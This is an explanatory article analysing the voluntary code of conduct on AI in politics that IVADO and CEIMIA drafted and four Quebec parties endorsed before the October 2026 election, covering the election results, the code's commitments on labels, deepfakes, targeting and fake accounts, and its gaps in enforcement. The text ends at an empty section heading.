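# Quebec's code of conduct on AI in politics and its endorsement by four parties in 2026

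## How Quebec's parties came to endorse the code

On 24 August 2026, six weeks before a general election, four political parties in the Canadian province of Quebec endorsed a voluntary code of conduct on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in politics. Two Montreal organisations, the research consortium IVADO and the expertise centre CEIMIA, had published it ten months earlier as the Code of Conduct for the Use of AI by Québec Political Parties. A party that endorses the code promises, among other things, to be open about how it uses AI and not to deceive voters with it, but takes on no new legal duty.

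IVADO (2026) named the four parties that endorsed the code in its announcement: the Coalition avenir Québec (CAQ), the Quebec Liberal Party (PLQ, after its French name), the Parti Québécois (PQ) and Québec solidaire (QS). All four had members in the National Assembly, the province's legislature. A fifth party with members there, the Parti conservateur du Québec (PCQ), did not endorse the code, and IVADO did not mention it.

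### The parties and the election of 5 October

Quebec's parties divide over sovereignty, meaning independence from Canada, as well as over the usual questions of left and right.

| Party | What it is | Seats before the election (of 125) | Seats won on 5 October (of 127) | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAQ | Centre-right nationalist party, in government since 2018; Premier Christine Fréchette led it into the election | 79 | 0 | 13% |
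| PLQ | Federalist party near the centre and the official opposition; leader Charles Milliard | 18 | 39 | 24% |
| QS | Left-wing party in favour of sovereignty; Ruba Ghazal was its candidate for premier | 11 | 9 | 12% |
| PQ | The main party of sovereignty, with a promise of a referendum; leader Paul St-Pierre Plamondon | 7 | 60 | 28% |
| PCQ | Right-wing federalist party; leader Éric Duhaime | 1 | 19 | 21% |

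The seat counts before the vote come from 98.5 Montréal's *Le Parti québécois formera le prochain gouvernement* (2026), which includes the PCQ's one member among ten independents. The vote shares come from The Canadian Press' *Five takeaways from Quebec election as Parti Québécois forms minority government* (2026). That election-night report gave the Liberals 40 seats, but they had 39 after the later count. The PQ finished four seats short of a majority and formed a minority government.

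The code covers less of Quebec politics after the election. In August the endorsing parties held 115 of the 125 seats, and the one party outside the code held a single seat. The endorsing parties now hold 108 of 127, but the party that was governing when it endorsed the code has no members left in the Assembly, and about one voter in five chose the party that stayed out. This was hard to predict in late August. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Christine Fréchette*, polls at the start of the campaign had the PQ first and the CAQ second, and the PCQ gained ground only as the campaign went on.

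### The report that proposed a party code

IVADO and CEIMIA, the organisations behind the code, have no authority over political parties. IVADO is a consortium that conducts AI research, offers training and helps people use research findings. Université de Montréal leads it, with Polytechnique Montréal, HEC Montréal, Université Laval and McGill University as partners. CEIMIA, the Montréal International Center of Expertise in Artificial Intelligence, works with governments, civil society and companies on practical tools for responsible AI. It also supports the experts of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body now integrated with the OECD.

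The two began a joint project on AI and elections in the spring of 2024. Its first product was a plain-language review of the research, dated 2024, though IVADO seems to have put it online in January 2025. *AI and Democracy* (Boine, 2024) covers personally targeted political messages, deepfakes, and false information more generally. To address targeted messages, it proposes "a common code of conduct shared by political parties" on AI that uses personal data, along with citizen monitoring of targeting and public education campaigns. The same list includes stricter measures for lawmakers to adopt: a right for voters to have their data erased, regular audits of how parties target people, and heavier sanctions for misuse.

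The code was first proposed alongside other measures, a good part of them legal. Boine proposed it for data and targeting, but the finished text also covers deepfakes, chatbots and fake accounts. The review contains an argument for that wider scope, though Boine made it about a legal ban. Boine argued that outlawing political deepfakes would probably not deter foreign actors but should discourage official campaigns from using them. A code that only parties can endorse has the same reach, since it can affect what a party's own staff and candidates do but not what anonymous and foreign producers do.

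### The techniques in question

A **targeted message** is sent to people chosen for what a campaign knows or infers about them. Boine illustrated how a campaign might make one with an invented candidate in a large city. A firm surveys a representative sample of residents about their habits, political concerns and use of media. Analysts use AI to find patterns in the answers, for instance that people with certain traits worry about the environment while people with other traits seldom vote, and they divide the city into groups accordingly. The firm designs and tests different advertisements for each group. To work out which group each voter belongs to, it combines the official list of electors with the party's own records and whatever it can buy from data brokers, including the identifier of the voter's phone. A platform such as Facebook delivers the advertisements, and the firm uses the responses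 to refine the next round.

In France, the politician Éric Zemmour sought to promote his candidacy among Jewish internet users. He used a data broker who had compiled a file of people "interested in antisemitism in France and Europe", and an investigation followed. This targeting required only a bought list. AI matters here mostly because it makes it practical to sort everyone this way and to write many versions of a message.

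A **deepfake** is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In a fake recording in Slovakia, a candidate seemed to tell a journalist about a plan to buy votes. Deepfakes are usually, but not always, meant to deceive. Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, used deepfakes of himself to keep campaigning from prison. This is presumably why the code rules out only deepfakes that aim to mislead voters.

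A **chatbot**, which the code calls a conversational agent, answers questions in conversation. The city of Markham, Ontario, worked with IBM to put one on its website to answer residents' questions about elections. Chatbots may give wrong or slanted answers. In the summer of 2024, Boine's team asked ChatGPT which party leader was most likely to help Quebec succeed. In French, it seemed to favour François Legault, then premier and leader of the CAQ, while its answer in English was more neutral. The exercise shows why people who test mainly in English could miss a problem in French. But it was informal, covered only one product and took place more than two years before the 2026 vote, so it can't establish how chatbots treated the parties in this campaign.

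The last two terms are easy to confuse. A **label** is a notice, visible to any viewer, that content was made with AI. Anthony Furey, a candidate for mayor of Toronto, used unlabelled AI-made pictures, including one of a dystopian Toronto full of homeless people. A **watermark** lets someone check where content came from, and viewers may not notice it. The makers of AI systems can watermark what their systems produce so that others can recognise it as artificial. The code uses watermarks for nearly the opposite purpose, as parties undertake to mark their own messages so that people can confirm they are authentic.

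Such marks could help with fakes like an edited video from an election in Pakistan, in which a parliamentary candidate appeared to call for a boycott of the vote. If the candidate's party had marked all its real videos, a journalist could have seen that this one had no mark. The Slovak recording is a harder case because it passed for a private conversation, and a genuine recording of one wouldn't have carried a party's mark either.

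### The draft and its publication

Three academics with ties to IVADO wrote the code. Catherine Régis, of Université de Montréal, is IVADO's director of social innovation and international policy and holds a research chair at Mila, the Montreal AI institute. Christian Gagné is at Université Laval, its Institute for Intelligence and Data, and Mila. Marc-Antoine Dilhac is at Université de Montréal and OBVIA, a Quebec observatory on the effects of AI on society.

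When the code was published on 28 October 2025, IVADO (2025) explained that its authors had invited the leadership of the major parties to "enrich and refine" it, and listed the CAQ, QS, the PLQ, the PQ and the Conservatives (PCQ). IVADO did not report which parties accepted or what changes they requested, so it is hard to tell how far the wording reflects their wishes. Because the PCQ had been invited, exclusion from the drafting does not explain why it did not endorse the code in August.

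The French version, IVADO and CEIMIA's *Proposition de code de bonne conduite pour l'utilisation de l'IA* (2025), is written as if parties had already agreed to it. Its preamble ends with "nous, les partis signataires" ("we, the signatory parties"), which introduces the commitments. On the day of publication, the CAQ, then in government under Legault, and QS, then in opposition, had endorsed only "the principles of this proposal", not the text itself. The PLQ and the PQ had not yet taken a public position that IVADO could report.

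### The motion of 24 March 2026

Two of the parties were changing leaders that winter. Pablo Rodriguez resigned as Liberal leader in December, and Milliard took over in February. Legault announced in January that he would step down, and the CAQ chose Fréchette to replace him in April. The code returned to public attention on 21 March, when *La Presse* ran a special feature on AI and elections that included an interview with the code's authors. The National Assembly took up the code three days later.

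Public knowledge of the Assembly's decision comes mainly from IVADO's *AI and Elections* (2026), an announcement of 26 March. IVADO reported that on 24 March the Assembly unanimously adopted a motion calling on all the parties represented in it to adhere to the code "without delay". IVADO quoted only those two words of the motion, did not name its movers, and did not mention any request that the government prepare legislation. This account suggests that the Assembly only urged parties to sign up to a voluntary text, but it does not show that the motion contained nothing else. IVADO was promoting its own code, and launched a video explaining it in the same announcement, so it could easily have left out a clause about future laws. A motion of this kind expresses the Assembly's wish and does not bind the parties.

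The PCQ gained a seat on the day of the motion, so whether the motion was addressed to it depends on the hour. The party had won close to 13 per cent of the vote in 2022 but no seats. paNOW's *Quebec Conservatives nab their only legislature seat with ex-CAQ member joining party* (2026) reported that Maïté Blanchette Vézina, a former CAQ minister who had sat as an independent since September, joined the Conservatives on Tuesday 24 March. Assemblée nationale's *Documents tabled on Wednesday, March 25, 2026* (2026) includes her letter informing the Assembly's president that she would now sit for the PCQ. The letter is dated the 24th, and the president tabled it the next day.

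The motion concerned the PCQ if the vote came after her move, but not if it came before, when the party was not yet represented in the Assembly. The dates alone don't show which came first. Either way, "unanimously" is poor evidence that the PCQ ever supported the code, since at most one person could have voted on its behalf, and she had changed parties that day.

By August the PCQ's status was no longer ambiguous. Blanchette Vézina was still its member in the National Assembly, so the party had a seat there when IVADO announced the endorsements. She later won the riding of La Peltrie, near Quebec City, for the PCQ, as Martin (2026) reported on election night in *Une vague conservatrice balaye la région de Québec*. IVADO's wording, "four political parties represented in the National Assembly", is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean every party in the Assembly.

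### From the motion to the endorsement

The next step was meant to come "without delay" but took exactly five months. In that time, the CAQ and QS went from endorsing the principles to endorsing the code, and the PLQ and the PQ joined them. IVADO published a statement from each party with the announcement, and the statements differ a good deal on what the parties thought they had agreed to. IVADO and CEIMIA offered training for party teams and practical tools, including a guide from Université Laval on labelling the use of AI.

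The campaign opened three days later, on 27 August. The code asks each party to inform its candidates and staff of the code's terms and to train them in the risks of AI. Each of the four endorsing parties had a candidate in all 127 ridings, for a total of 508.

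## What the code asks of a party

The code has a page of background and about twenty commitments in four parts: transparency, responsible use, security and governance, and awareness and prevention. None of them requires a party to give up AI. The background section credits AI with expanding the capacity "to enrich political life" and calls it crucial for parties to understand citizens better, which is also why campaigns collect data on voters.

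The code has a French text, dated October 2025, and an undated English text, IVADO and CEIMIA's *Proposed Code of Conduct for the Use of AI*. The English title still includes "Proposed", although four parties have endorsed the code. The two texts differ in several places, and neither has a rule on which one prevails.

The commitments also differ considerably in strength, from some that a party could break with a single post to others that it could hardly break at all.

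| Strength | What the parties commit to |
|---|---|
| Prohibition, whatever the party meant | No use of AI to create false social media accounts that boost the party's messages; no use of AI to influence opinion through manipulation, provocation, cyberbullying or voters' vulnerabilities |
| Prohibition that depends on intent | No AI messages meant to deceive or manipulate voters; no deepfakes meant to mislead them |
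| Duty to do a definite thing | Get consent for personal data; give reasons for targeted messages; disclose foreign suppliers; label unreviewed AI messages; mark messages as authentic; send chatbot users to official information; remove content that violates the code; report fakes to platforms; report attacks to the authorities; inform and train staff |
| Duty of effort | Seek to avoid certain foreign suppliers; contribute to a common labelling system; take active measures to secure AI systems; promote AI literacy |
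| Proposal | A monitoring group; a dialogue with online platforms |

### Data, targeting and foreign suppliers

The consent clause requires a party's AI systems to target and personalise messages using only personal information from people who agreed to its collection. IVADO and CEIMIA describe this as consistent with the parties' existing privacy duties, so the clause may add little for a party that obeys the law.

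The clause covers consent to collection, which leaves out much of what AI does with data. The campaign in Boine's example used AI to infer voters' political concerns from their addresses and postal codes. A voter might have agreed to give a party that information without agreeing to the inference, and the clause doesn't clearly require a second agreement. The clause also doesn't fit the official list of electors well, which the same campaign used, because people are on the list to vote rather than to receive tailored messages from parties.

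People who receive targeted messages generated by AI (in French, "ciblés et créés par de l'IA") must be able to find out, in plain language, the general reasons they received them. If staff write a message themselves and use AI only to choose who gets it, the party doesn't have to explain the choice. This gap is strange, because sorting voters is one of the main things AI makes easier.

Two further clauses deal with foreign suppliers. A party that uses a foreign AI provider or data broker "to design and disseminate political advertising" must disclose this, for instance on its website. The best-known chatbots come from American companies, so the clause could affect any party that drafts advertisements with one. But the wording uses "and" in both languages, so read strictly, it wouldn't apply to a party that designs an advertisement with ChatGPT and distributes it by other means. Requiring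 disclosure for either activity seems closer to the purpose, since few suppliers do both. The text also doesn't specify whether the party must name the supplier or only disclose that it has one.

The other clause is much weaker. Parties "shall seek to avoid" foreign suppliers that do not adhere to Quebec's democratic values or its laws, including the Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms. A party that looked for an alternative, found none and hired such a supplier would still have complied. The drafters also did not specify who decides whether a company adheres to Quebec's values.

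### Labels and watermarks

Parties promise to clearly identify only those AI-generated messages "not reviewed or approved by a human", whether text, video, images or audio. Someone in a campaign normally looks at a leaflet or a video before it goes out, and the party then doesn't have to label it. The code would not have required a label on Furey's AI-made pictures of a dystopian Toronto if anyone on the campaign approved them before publication, as seems likely.

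The English wording is slightly ambiguous, as it could mean that a message needs a label unless a person has both reviewed and approved it. The French is clearer. It refers to messages "non révisés ni approuvés" (neither reviewed nor approved), so either step removes the duty to label. Under this wording, a manager who approves a batch of messages without reading them exempts the whole batch.

Régis, Gagné and Dilhac (2025), who wrote the code, give a broader account in their summary on IVADO's website. They say parties "pledge to clearly label AI-generated content" and mention no exception. A voter who relied on that summary could reasonably but wrongly conclude that an unlabelled picture from an endorsing party was not made with AI.

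The summary has some basis in the text. In a separate clause that doesn't mention human review, the parties agree to help develop and introduce a standard label that lets everyone recognise AI-generated political messages. Perhaps the expectation was that all AI content would eventually carry this label. But the parties promise only to contribute to the system, not to label everything in the meantime.

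There is a reasonable argument for the exception, though IVADO and CEIMIA do not make it in the code, and it works better for text than for realistic pictures. Someone who approves a message takes responsibility for it, much as a politician does for a speech that an assistant wrote. Voters might also soon ignore labels if every text that AI had touched needed one. But a manager's approval does not help a viewer who mistakes an invented scene for a photograph. CEST, Quebec's public advisory body on the ethics of science and technology, recommended mandatory labelling of synthetic political content as a measure separate from a voluntary code.

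The practical guidance offered to parties is also stricter. IVADO referred them to a labelling guide from Université Laval, presumably *Images générées ou modifiées par l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), which the university wrote for its own community and which covers only images. The guide requires a written notice, not just a symbol, on any image that AI generated or considerably altered, even if a person has checked it. Minor retouching, such as cropping or changing the brightness, needs no notice. For sensitive images, the guide also recommends or requires validation before publication, depending on the context. A party that followed the guide would label many images that the code allows it to leave unlabelled.

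The university also offers a free online tool that adds the notice in a few clicks. *Identifier les images créées par l'IA pour préserver la confiance* (Université Laval, 2026) links the tool to the code's transparency commitments and to the coming election campaign.

Under a separate clause, each party promises to put "watermarks or other authentication markers" on its political messages so that people can check where they came from. The clause applies whether or not a message was made with AI or reviewed by a person. A speech filmed with an ordinary camera and an AI-made picture that staff approved would both carry the party's mark but no label. Only an AI message that nobody reviewed would need both a mark and a label.

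This combination could mislead people. Someone who checks an AI-made picture and finds the party's mark learns that the party issued it, but could easily take "authentic" to mean that the scene is real. Content Credentials, which use a standard called C2PA, can attach to a file a record of where it came from, how it was made and some of the changes since. A party could use such a record to both confirm a picture's origin and disclose the use of AI. The code doesn't require the mark to contain that information. Viewers might not look for it anyway, which is presumably why Université Laval requires the visible notice even on files that have such a record.

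It is also unclear how a party would mark a paper leaflet or a plain-text message. A logo might count as an "authentication marker", but anyone can copy one.

### Deception, manipulation and fake accounts

The two central prohibitions depend on the party's intent. Parties agree not to use AI for messages "with intent to deceive or manipulate the electorate", and not to generate deepfakes "with intent to mislead voters". A false message that results from an honest mistake breaks neither promise. Deception under the code includes "deliberate disregard for fact-checking", so staff can't excuse a false message by choosing not to check it, but the clause doesn't cover ordinary carelessness.

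The clause on deceptive messages also lists misinformation. The word fits badly in a rule about intent, because researchers generally use it for falsehoods people spread without knowing they are false. The drafters most likely wanted to name every kind of false content and did not mean to make honest mistakes a violation.

Summaries of the code tend to omit the condition of intent. In March 2026 IVADO described the prohibition as covering "a failure to fact-check", without the word "deliberate". In August it wrote that parties would refrain from misleading content "likely to mislead voters", and the French version of the announcement, *Quatre partis politiques majeurs au Québec adhèrent au Code de bonne conduite* (IVADO, 2026), uses the same test. *La Presse* went further, writing that the code asks parties "de ne pas faire d'hypertrucage", not to make deepfakes at all. *Les partis adoptent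 un code de conduite sur l'IA* (Niquet, 2026) quoted that passage on the day of the endorsement. *La Presse*'s wording would bar a leader from using a deepfake of himself, as Imran Khan did from prison.

The difference matters most when someone accuses a party of a violation. Outsiders can judge whether a video is likely to mislead people, but they can rarely prove what the staff who made it intended. A party can therefore answer nearly any accusation under the actual text by denying that it meant to deceive.

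The French and English versions also differ here. The English version prohibits using AI to "generate or disseminate" messages with intent to "deceive or manipulate", while the French uses "and" in both places ("générer et diffuser", "tromper et … manipuler"). Read literally, the French would allow a party to manipulate voters as long as it didn't also deceive them. Few people would read it that way, but a party that wanted a narrow reading could use the French wording to support one.

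The next clause prohibits the use of AI to influence opinion through manipulation, provocation, cyberbullying or the exploitation of voters' vulnerabilities, and it has no test of intent. This may be the broadest prohibition in the code, since much ordinary campaigning is meant to provoke and the code defines none of the four terms. In the English version, the parties "shall ensure that AI systems are not used" in these ways, which could make them answerable for other people's conduct. The French version, "veillent à ne pas utiliser", covers only the parties' own conduct and is surely closer to what they thought they were accepting.

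The code's firmest prohibition is on fake accounts. Parties agree not to use AI to create false social media accounts that increase the reach or impact of their messages. This leaves little to interpret, because the person behind an account either exists or doesn't. The clause covers only accounts that serve this purpose, but a party would have few other reasons to create one. Its weak point is the verb "create". If a staff member opens twenty false accounts by hand and then has AI write all the posts, the party has not, strictly speaking, used AI to create the accounts.

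### Security, governance and training

The third part is mostly about protecting the parties themselves. They commit to taking "active measures" to secure their AI systems against data breaches, hacking and malicious use. In the English version the aim is to "mitigate" these risks, while in the French it is to avoid them ("éviter"), which no party could guarantee. Parties must also promptly report attacks and disinformation campaigns against them to "the competent authorities". The code does not name these authorities, so a party would have to decide for itself whether to call Élections Québec, which runs the province's elections, or the police.

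The code's closest provision to oversight is a proposed monitoring group. The group would "consider" how to implement the code and whether to amend Quebec's laws, and would help share good practice and technical measures for cybersecurity. The code does not mention any power to investigate a party or rule on a dispute. In the French text, the parties would share practices "entre eux" (among themselves), which suggests that they would be the group's members, but the English text omits those words. Neither version specifies who would convene the group, or by when.

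The provision on dialogue with online platforms is just as loose. The parties "propose to initiate" it to explore joint measures to protect elections. A party could take no part in either project without breaking the code.

The training duty in the fourth part is more definite. It covers candidates, representatives and, in the English version, "volunteers". The French version has "militantes et militants" (party activists), which is a different but overlapping group, since a student who hands out leaflets for an afternoon is a volunteer but perhaps not an activist. The parties also commit to promoting AI literacy and critical thinking among citizens, but the code has no measure of how much promotion is enough.

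### Five invented cases

Suppose a party worker asks a chatbot to draft a leaflet on housing, and the campaign manager corrects two sentences and approves it. The leaflet does not need an AI label, because a human reviewed the text. The party should mark it as authentic, though how to do this on paper is unclear, and may have to disclose on its website that it used a foreign AI provider. Suppose instead that the chatbot invented a statistic and the manager missed it. The party has not broken the prohibition on deceptive messages unless the manager deliberately avoided checking. IVADO's March summary omits that condition and refers only to a "failure to fact-check", so under its wording the party would have broken the prohibition.

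A harder case is a satirical video in which a party uses AI to show a rival leader auctioning off a hospital, with an on-screen notice that the scene is AI-made satire. The notice is voluntary because staff approved the video. The code does not forbid deepfakes of rivals as such, and the notice is good evidence that the party did not intend to mislead anyone. It is not conclusive, because a party could make the notice tiny or expect supporters to crop it out. The rival might also complain of provocation or cyberbullying, which the code prohibits whether or not viewers are fooled, so the notice would be no defence. The code has no rule on the consent of the person shown, but Université Laval's guide prohibits creating an image of a real person without that person's consent, so a still from this video would break the guide's rule with or without a notice.

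The labelling clause affects mass personalised email most. If a party's AI system picks out 4,000 parents who signed a petition on daycare and writes each of them a slightly different message, the party needs their consent to collect the data and must let them find out in general terms why they received the email. It must also authenticate the messages, and label them unless a human reviewed or approved them. The staff will not read all 4,000 emails. They might read twenty, or approve only the instructions they gave the system, and the text does not settle whether that counts as review or approval. The ordinary meaning of "messages … not reviewed or approved by a human" favours a label on every email that no one saw, but a party could answer that it approved the mailing as a whole.

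It is also unclear how much the party must tell these parents. "You signed our daycare petition" and "our software rated you as easy to persuade" are both general reasons, but a party would be much less eager to disclose the second. If the system selected parents in financial trouble and the email played on their fear of losing a daycare place, the party would probably be exploiting voters' vulnerabilities, which the code forbids even if everything in the email is true.

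If a voter asks a party's chatbot where to vote, the party must direct the voter to official electoral information online, which in practice means Élections Québec's website. The English and French versions of the code differ slightly on whether the chatbot may also give an address. In English, the party must not prioritise responses "generated solely by such agents", so an answer drawn from official data, with a link, seems fine. The French has no equivalent of "solely" and puts official information ahead of any answer the chatbot generates. The safest design under both versions is to give the link first and perhaps nothing else. A chatbot that gives a wrong address and no link violates this clause even if nobody meant to deceive the voter. Chatbot answers that count as "political messages" are also the clearest case for a label, since no human reviews them before the user reads them. An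 answer about the party's tax policy surely counts, but a polling address might not. None of this applies to ChatGPT or other general chatbots that voters consult on their own.

The code is weakest in the last case, although the conduct in it is the worst. A volunteer makes a fake recording of a rival leader promising to close a hospital, and a candidate who believes it is real shares it. The volunteer meant to mislead voters, so if the volunteer's act counts as the party's, the party has broken the deepfake clause. But the code commits only the party. It mentions volunteers and candidates only as people the party must inform and train, and it does not specify when the party is responsible for what they do.

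The code is even harder to apply to the candidate's part. The deepfake clause covers generating a deepfake but doesn't mention sharing one. The prohibition on deceptive messages covers dissemination, at least in English, but it requires intent and applies to using AI systems to disseminate. Someone who taps "share" on a phone is not obviously using an AI system to do so. Read literally, the code might not cover even a candidate who knew the recording was fake.

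The party's clearest duty is to "remove immediately any content that violates this Code". This depends on the party accepting that the recording violates the code, and on the candidate's cooperation if the recording is on a personal account. The code does not specify whether "immediately" runs from publication or from the moment the party finds out. The party has no duty to publish a correction or to tell the people who heard the recording that it was fake. If the targeted rival's party has endorsed the code, it must itself report to platforms any fraudulent content that circulates in its name, and report disinformation campaigns against it to the authorities.

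### What the text leaves out

The only consequence the code attaches to a violation is that the party must remove the content, and there is no penalty for a party that refuses. The code also has no complaints procedure, so a voter or rival who suspects a violation has no designated place to report it and no deadline for an answer. Because there is no arbiter, parties that disagree about a video can each apply their own reading of "manipulate" or "provocation", and the main evidence of the accused party's intent is its own account.

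Parties also have no duty to keep or publish records of their AI use. This makes the labelling clause almost impossible for outsiders to check, because a message that staff approved looks the same as one that nobody read. For images, Université Laval's guide recommends that users in riskier cases keep the source image, the final version, the name of the tool and a note of who validated the result. A similar record would let a party show that it had reviewed a message.

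The code does not define AI, so it is unclear whether a spelling corrector or a phone's automatic photo enhancement counts. It is also unclear whether a party is using an AI system when it buys advertising on Facebook and the platform's software chooses who sees it. The Facebook question matters most, because the consent clause applies to AI systems that parties "deploy", and a party could argue that Facebook deploys the software.

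The code has no start or end date and no procedure for withdrawing. The page footer of the French version describes it as a code for the use of AI "en campagnes électorales" (in election campaigns), but the title in both languages refers to political parties without that limit, and the background section mentions political communications as well as campaigns. If the code also applies outside campaigns, the PQ's promises still apply now that it governs. They would cover what it publishes as a party, but the code contains no commitment about what its ministers publish as a government.

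## The case for a voluntary code, and how such codes have fared elsewhere

On 27 October 2025, the day before the code came out, its three authors and Sophie Fallaha, CEIMIA's executive director, published an open letter in *La Presse* in favour of a code of conduct for AI. *Quand l'IA s'immisce dans les élections*, a policy brief by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and five colleagues, makes the case in more detail and for elections in any country. Of the seven, only Régis also co-wrote the code. The brief covers party codes in other places but not Quebec's, so they probably wrote it before October 2025.

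### Why parties might want a common rule

The brief's case for a code rests on competition between parties. Any campaign can now make deepfakes, tailor disinformation to particular voters or run automated accounts, and parties have not agreed on what makes an election fair under these conditions. A party that would rather avoid such methods may still feel forced to use more AI to keep up with its rivals. The rivals then feel the same pressure, and winning comes to matter more than the integrity of the election. A common code should let each party hold back because the others have promised the same.

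A promise from all the parties, even without penalties, may be enough if each would use deceptive AI only to keep up with its rivals, because then none has a reason to go first. But if a party would gain from a deceptive video whatever its rivals did, their promises give it no reason to hold back. The video might even work better if voters had come to expect honest campaigns.

The PQ may have been one of the more reluctant parties. On 24 March 2026, the day of the Assembly's motion, *La Presse* published an article by Charles Lecavalier that Régis and colleagues list among the coverage of their project. According to its headline, the PQ was ready to limit the use of AI provided that Duhaime, the PCQ's leader, agreed. Five months later the PQ endorsed the code without the PCQ. It may have decided that it could tolerate one rival outside the code, or signing may have constrained it little,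 since the code permits most of what a campaign would want to do with AI. In the second case, the endorsement is weak evidence that the code restrained anyone.

Parties can also adopt a voluntary code quickly, since it doesn't require a bill or a committee. In their brief, Régis and her co-authors argue that parties should start labelling AI content themselves because the problem is urgent, most election rules are older than generative AI, and few legislatures have adopted or even debated new ones. Régis made a similar point in IVADO's August announcement: "Quebec is choosing to act before harmful practices take hold." Even so, the Quebec parties endorsed their code only days before the campaign.

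A code can also include commitments that a law might not be able to impose. Boine notes that Canada's Criminal Code once barred people from publishing news they knew to be false if it was likely to harm a public interest. In 1992 the Supreme Court struck down this provision in the Zundel case, which concerned a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, because the government had not justified the limit on free expression. A party that promises not to deceive voters limits only its own speech, so its promise does not raise the same problem. Boine does not apply the case to party codes, but the comparison suggests that a code could be useful even where election laws are strict.

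### How much of the problem a party code can reach

Régis described the August endorsement as "strengthening our democracy's immune system against malicious uses of AI". Fallaha called it a strong step toward preserving citizens' trust, and said that a free choice depends on reliable, verifiable information free from manipulation. Both statements suggest a wider effect than a promise by four parties could have. Régis and colleagues use four recent elections to illustrate the danger, but only one is clearly a case for a party code.

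Before Brazil's elections of October 2024, the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates disinformation, found at least 75 instances in which local politicians or their supporters used AI to make images, audio or video to promote their own candidates or weaken opponents. Five female candidates were also targets of deepfake pornography. A code could restrain politicians and their staff, but it would have much less influence over supporters who act on their own.

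Romania's foreign intelligence service reported in December 2024 that Russia had tried to influence the presidential election, using AI-generated content and a large network of social media channels and AI-generated accounts. The electoral authority's systems also faced some 85,000 attacks. The Constitutional Court annulled the first round. No promise by Romanian parties would have prevented the interference or the attacks, because the threat came from abroad.

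In the American example, the leading AI models gave inconsistent information about the 2024 election in different languages. The companies that make the models are the ones who can correct this.

The Gabonese case is less clear. Recordings appeared online late in the 2023 campaign in which two opposition figures seemed to discuss strategy, alliances and outside support. The president accused the opposition of fomenting an uprising, while the opposition condemned the recordings as an "infamous" use of AI. A code would have helped only if a party had made or spread the recordings, and even then someone would have had to establish that they were fake.

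Régis and her co-authors don't expect a code to deal with all four cases. They also recommend that election authorities set up independent teams to respond to AI incidents, with parties as members so that everyone sees the emergency procedures as fair. For attacks from abroad, they propose an international group that could send rapid response teams to countries during elections.

### The missing penalties

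The main objection to Quebec's code is that nothing happens to a party that breaks it. A party could therefore get good publicity for signing and change very little.

Régis comes closest to replying when she calls a code only a "point de départ" (starting point). The brief's first recommendation is that governments update their election rules and seriously consider both banning deceptive AI content that aims to influence an election and requiring parties to label AI images, audio and video. Under the same recommendation, the rules should specify who is responsible for a violation, and the authorities that apply them should have enough money and technical expertise. Régis and her co-authors therefore accept much of the objection. Their reply is good if legislation follows, but it would fail if parties used the code to justify delaying legislation.

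A defender of the code could add that a party loses votes when it breaks a promise. If a party published a realistic AI-made video of a rival leader insulting nurses, critics could, besides arguing that the video was unfair, point out that the party had promised a few weeks earlier not to do this. Journalists could explain that easily. But someone would first have to notice the video and trace it to the party, and the party could dispute the charge because the code's rule on deepfakes depends on intent. This pressure also does not work on the PCQ, because it has not made the promise.

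The pressure would be stronger if Quebec's code followed the brief more closely. Régis and her co-authors want parties to label any content in which AI played more than a negligible part, avoid amplifying deceptive synthetic content, denounce those who publish or spread it, and monitor, verify and review their own use of AI after an election. Quebec's code has a much narrower labelling rule and no promise to denounce anyone or carry out a review. Broader labelling, denunciations and reviews would help outsiders catch a party breaking its word. The code does include the recommendations that rivals could less easily use against a party, such as staff training and chatbots that point to official information.

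The drafters may have left out the stricter measures so that more parties would sign, or the parties may have objected to them when the drafters invited comments. Some compromise is normal when four rivals have to accept one text. But leaving out these measures weakens the argument that breaking the code would hurt a party politically, because voters can't punish a violation that nobody can see.

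CEST, a public body that did not write the Quebec code, offers some support for a voluntary code in *IA et démocratie*. It recommends drafting one as part of its measures against deceptive practices, and studying whether those practices need regulation. It also proposes a digital register of political communications. The register would partly answer the objection, because journalists and rival parties could look through a party's messages in one place, although they still couldn't tell which ones a human had reviewed.

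### What existed by December 2026

IVADO and CEIMIA promised in August to keep supporting parties and others on AI and democracy. Most of the practical help was available before the vote, but the means of checking compliance apparently still did not exist two months after it.

| Measure | Where it came from | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory video | IVADO and CEIMIA, March 2026 | Published |
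| Training for party teams | IVADO and CEIMIA | On offer by August; no attendance figures in the announcement |
| Labelling guide and image-marking tool | Université Laval | Both available |
| Monitoring group | A proposal in the code | No sign that anyone had set it up |
| Post-election review | A recommendation in the brief by Régis and her co-authors, absent from the code | No sign of one |

Training is the part of the case for a voluntary code that depends least on penalties. Campaign workers who don't want to deceive anyone can still publish an invented statistic or share a fake recording, and the threat of punishment does little to prevent honest mistakes. But the endorsing parties had hundreds of candidates to train, plus staff and volunteers. A session for "party teams" may have reached only people at headquarters, who would then have had to pass the lessons on during the campaign.

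The labelling help came from Université Laval, which had its own needs in mind. Its guidelines on AI images, *Orientations d’application des images générées ou modifiées par IA*, suggest that users look in the university's image bank before they turn to AI, advice that is of no use to a campaign. The marking tool is easier for a party to adopt because it is open to the public. When Université Laval (2026) presented the tool in July, Jean-François Lalonde, a professor of electrical and computer engineering there, argued that people benefit from knowing when AI created or transformed an image.

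IVADO's video *An AI Code of Conduct for Political Parties* (2026) paired its invitation to parties with a call for citizens to stay vigilant about AI in elections. Such campaigns carry some risk. Boine cites research suggesting that informing voters about deepfakes could also lead them to disbelieve true information. A video that explains what parties have promised is probably safer than a general warning that anything might be fake.

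The monitoring group was only ever a proposal, and IVADO did not mention a post-election review when it announced the endorsements.

An obvious occasion to present a review of how parties had applied the code came on 28 October 2026, three weeks after the vote and exactly a year after the code's publication. IVADO, with CEIMIA, had organised *Démocraties à l’épreuve de l’IA*, a free morning of talks at the Grande Bibliothèque in Montreal. The programme included Régis, Dilhac, Fallaha and Kathia Légaré, an ethics adviser at CEST. The two main sessions were on foreign interference and digital violence against women in politics, and no session was about how parties had applied the code. The speakers may well have discussed it, since the programme left time for questions from the public, but a discussion would not amount to a review, which would need records from the parties or a systematic look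 at what they had published.

### Party codes in Switzerland and the European Union

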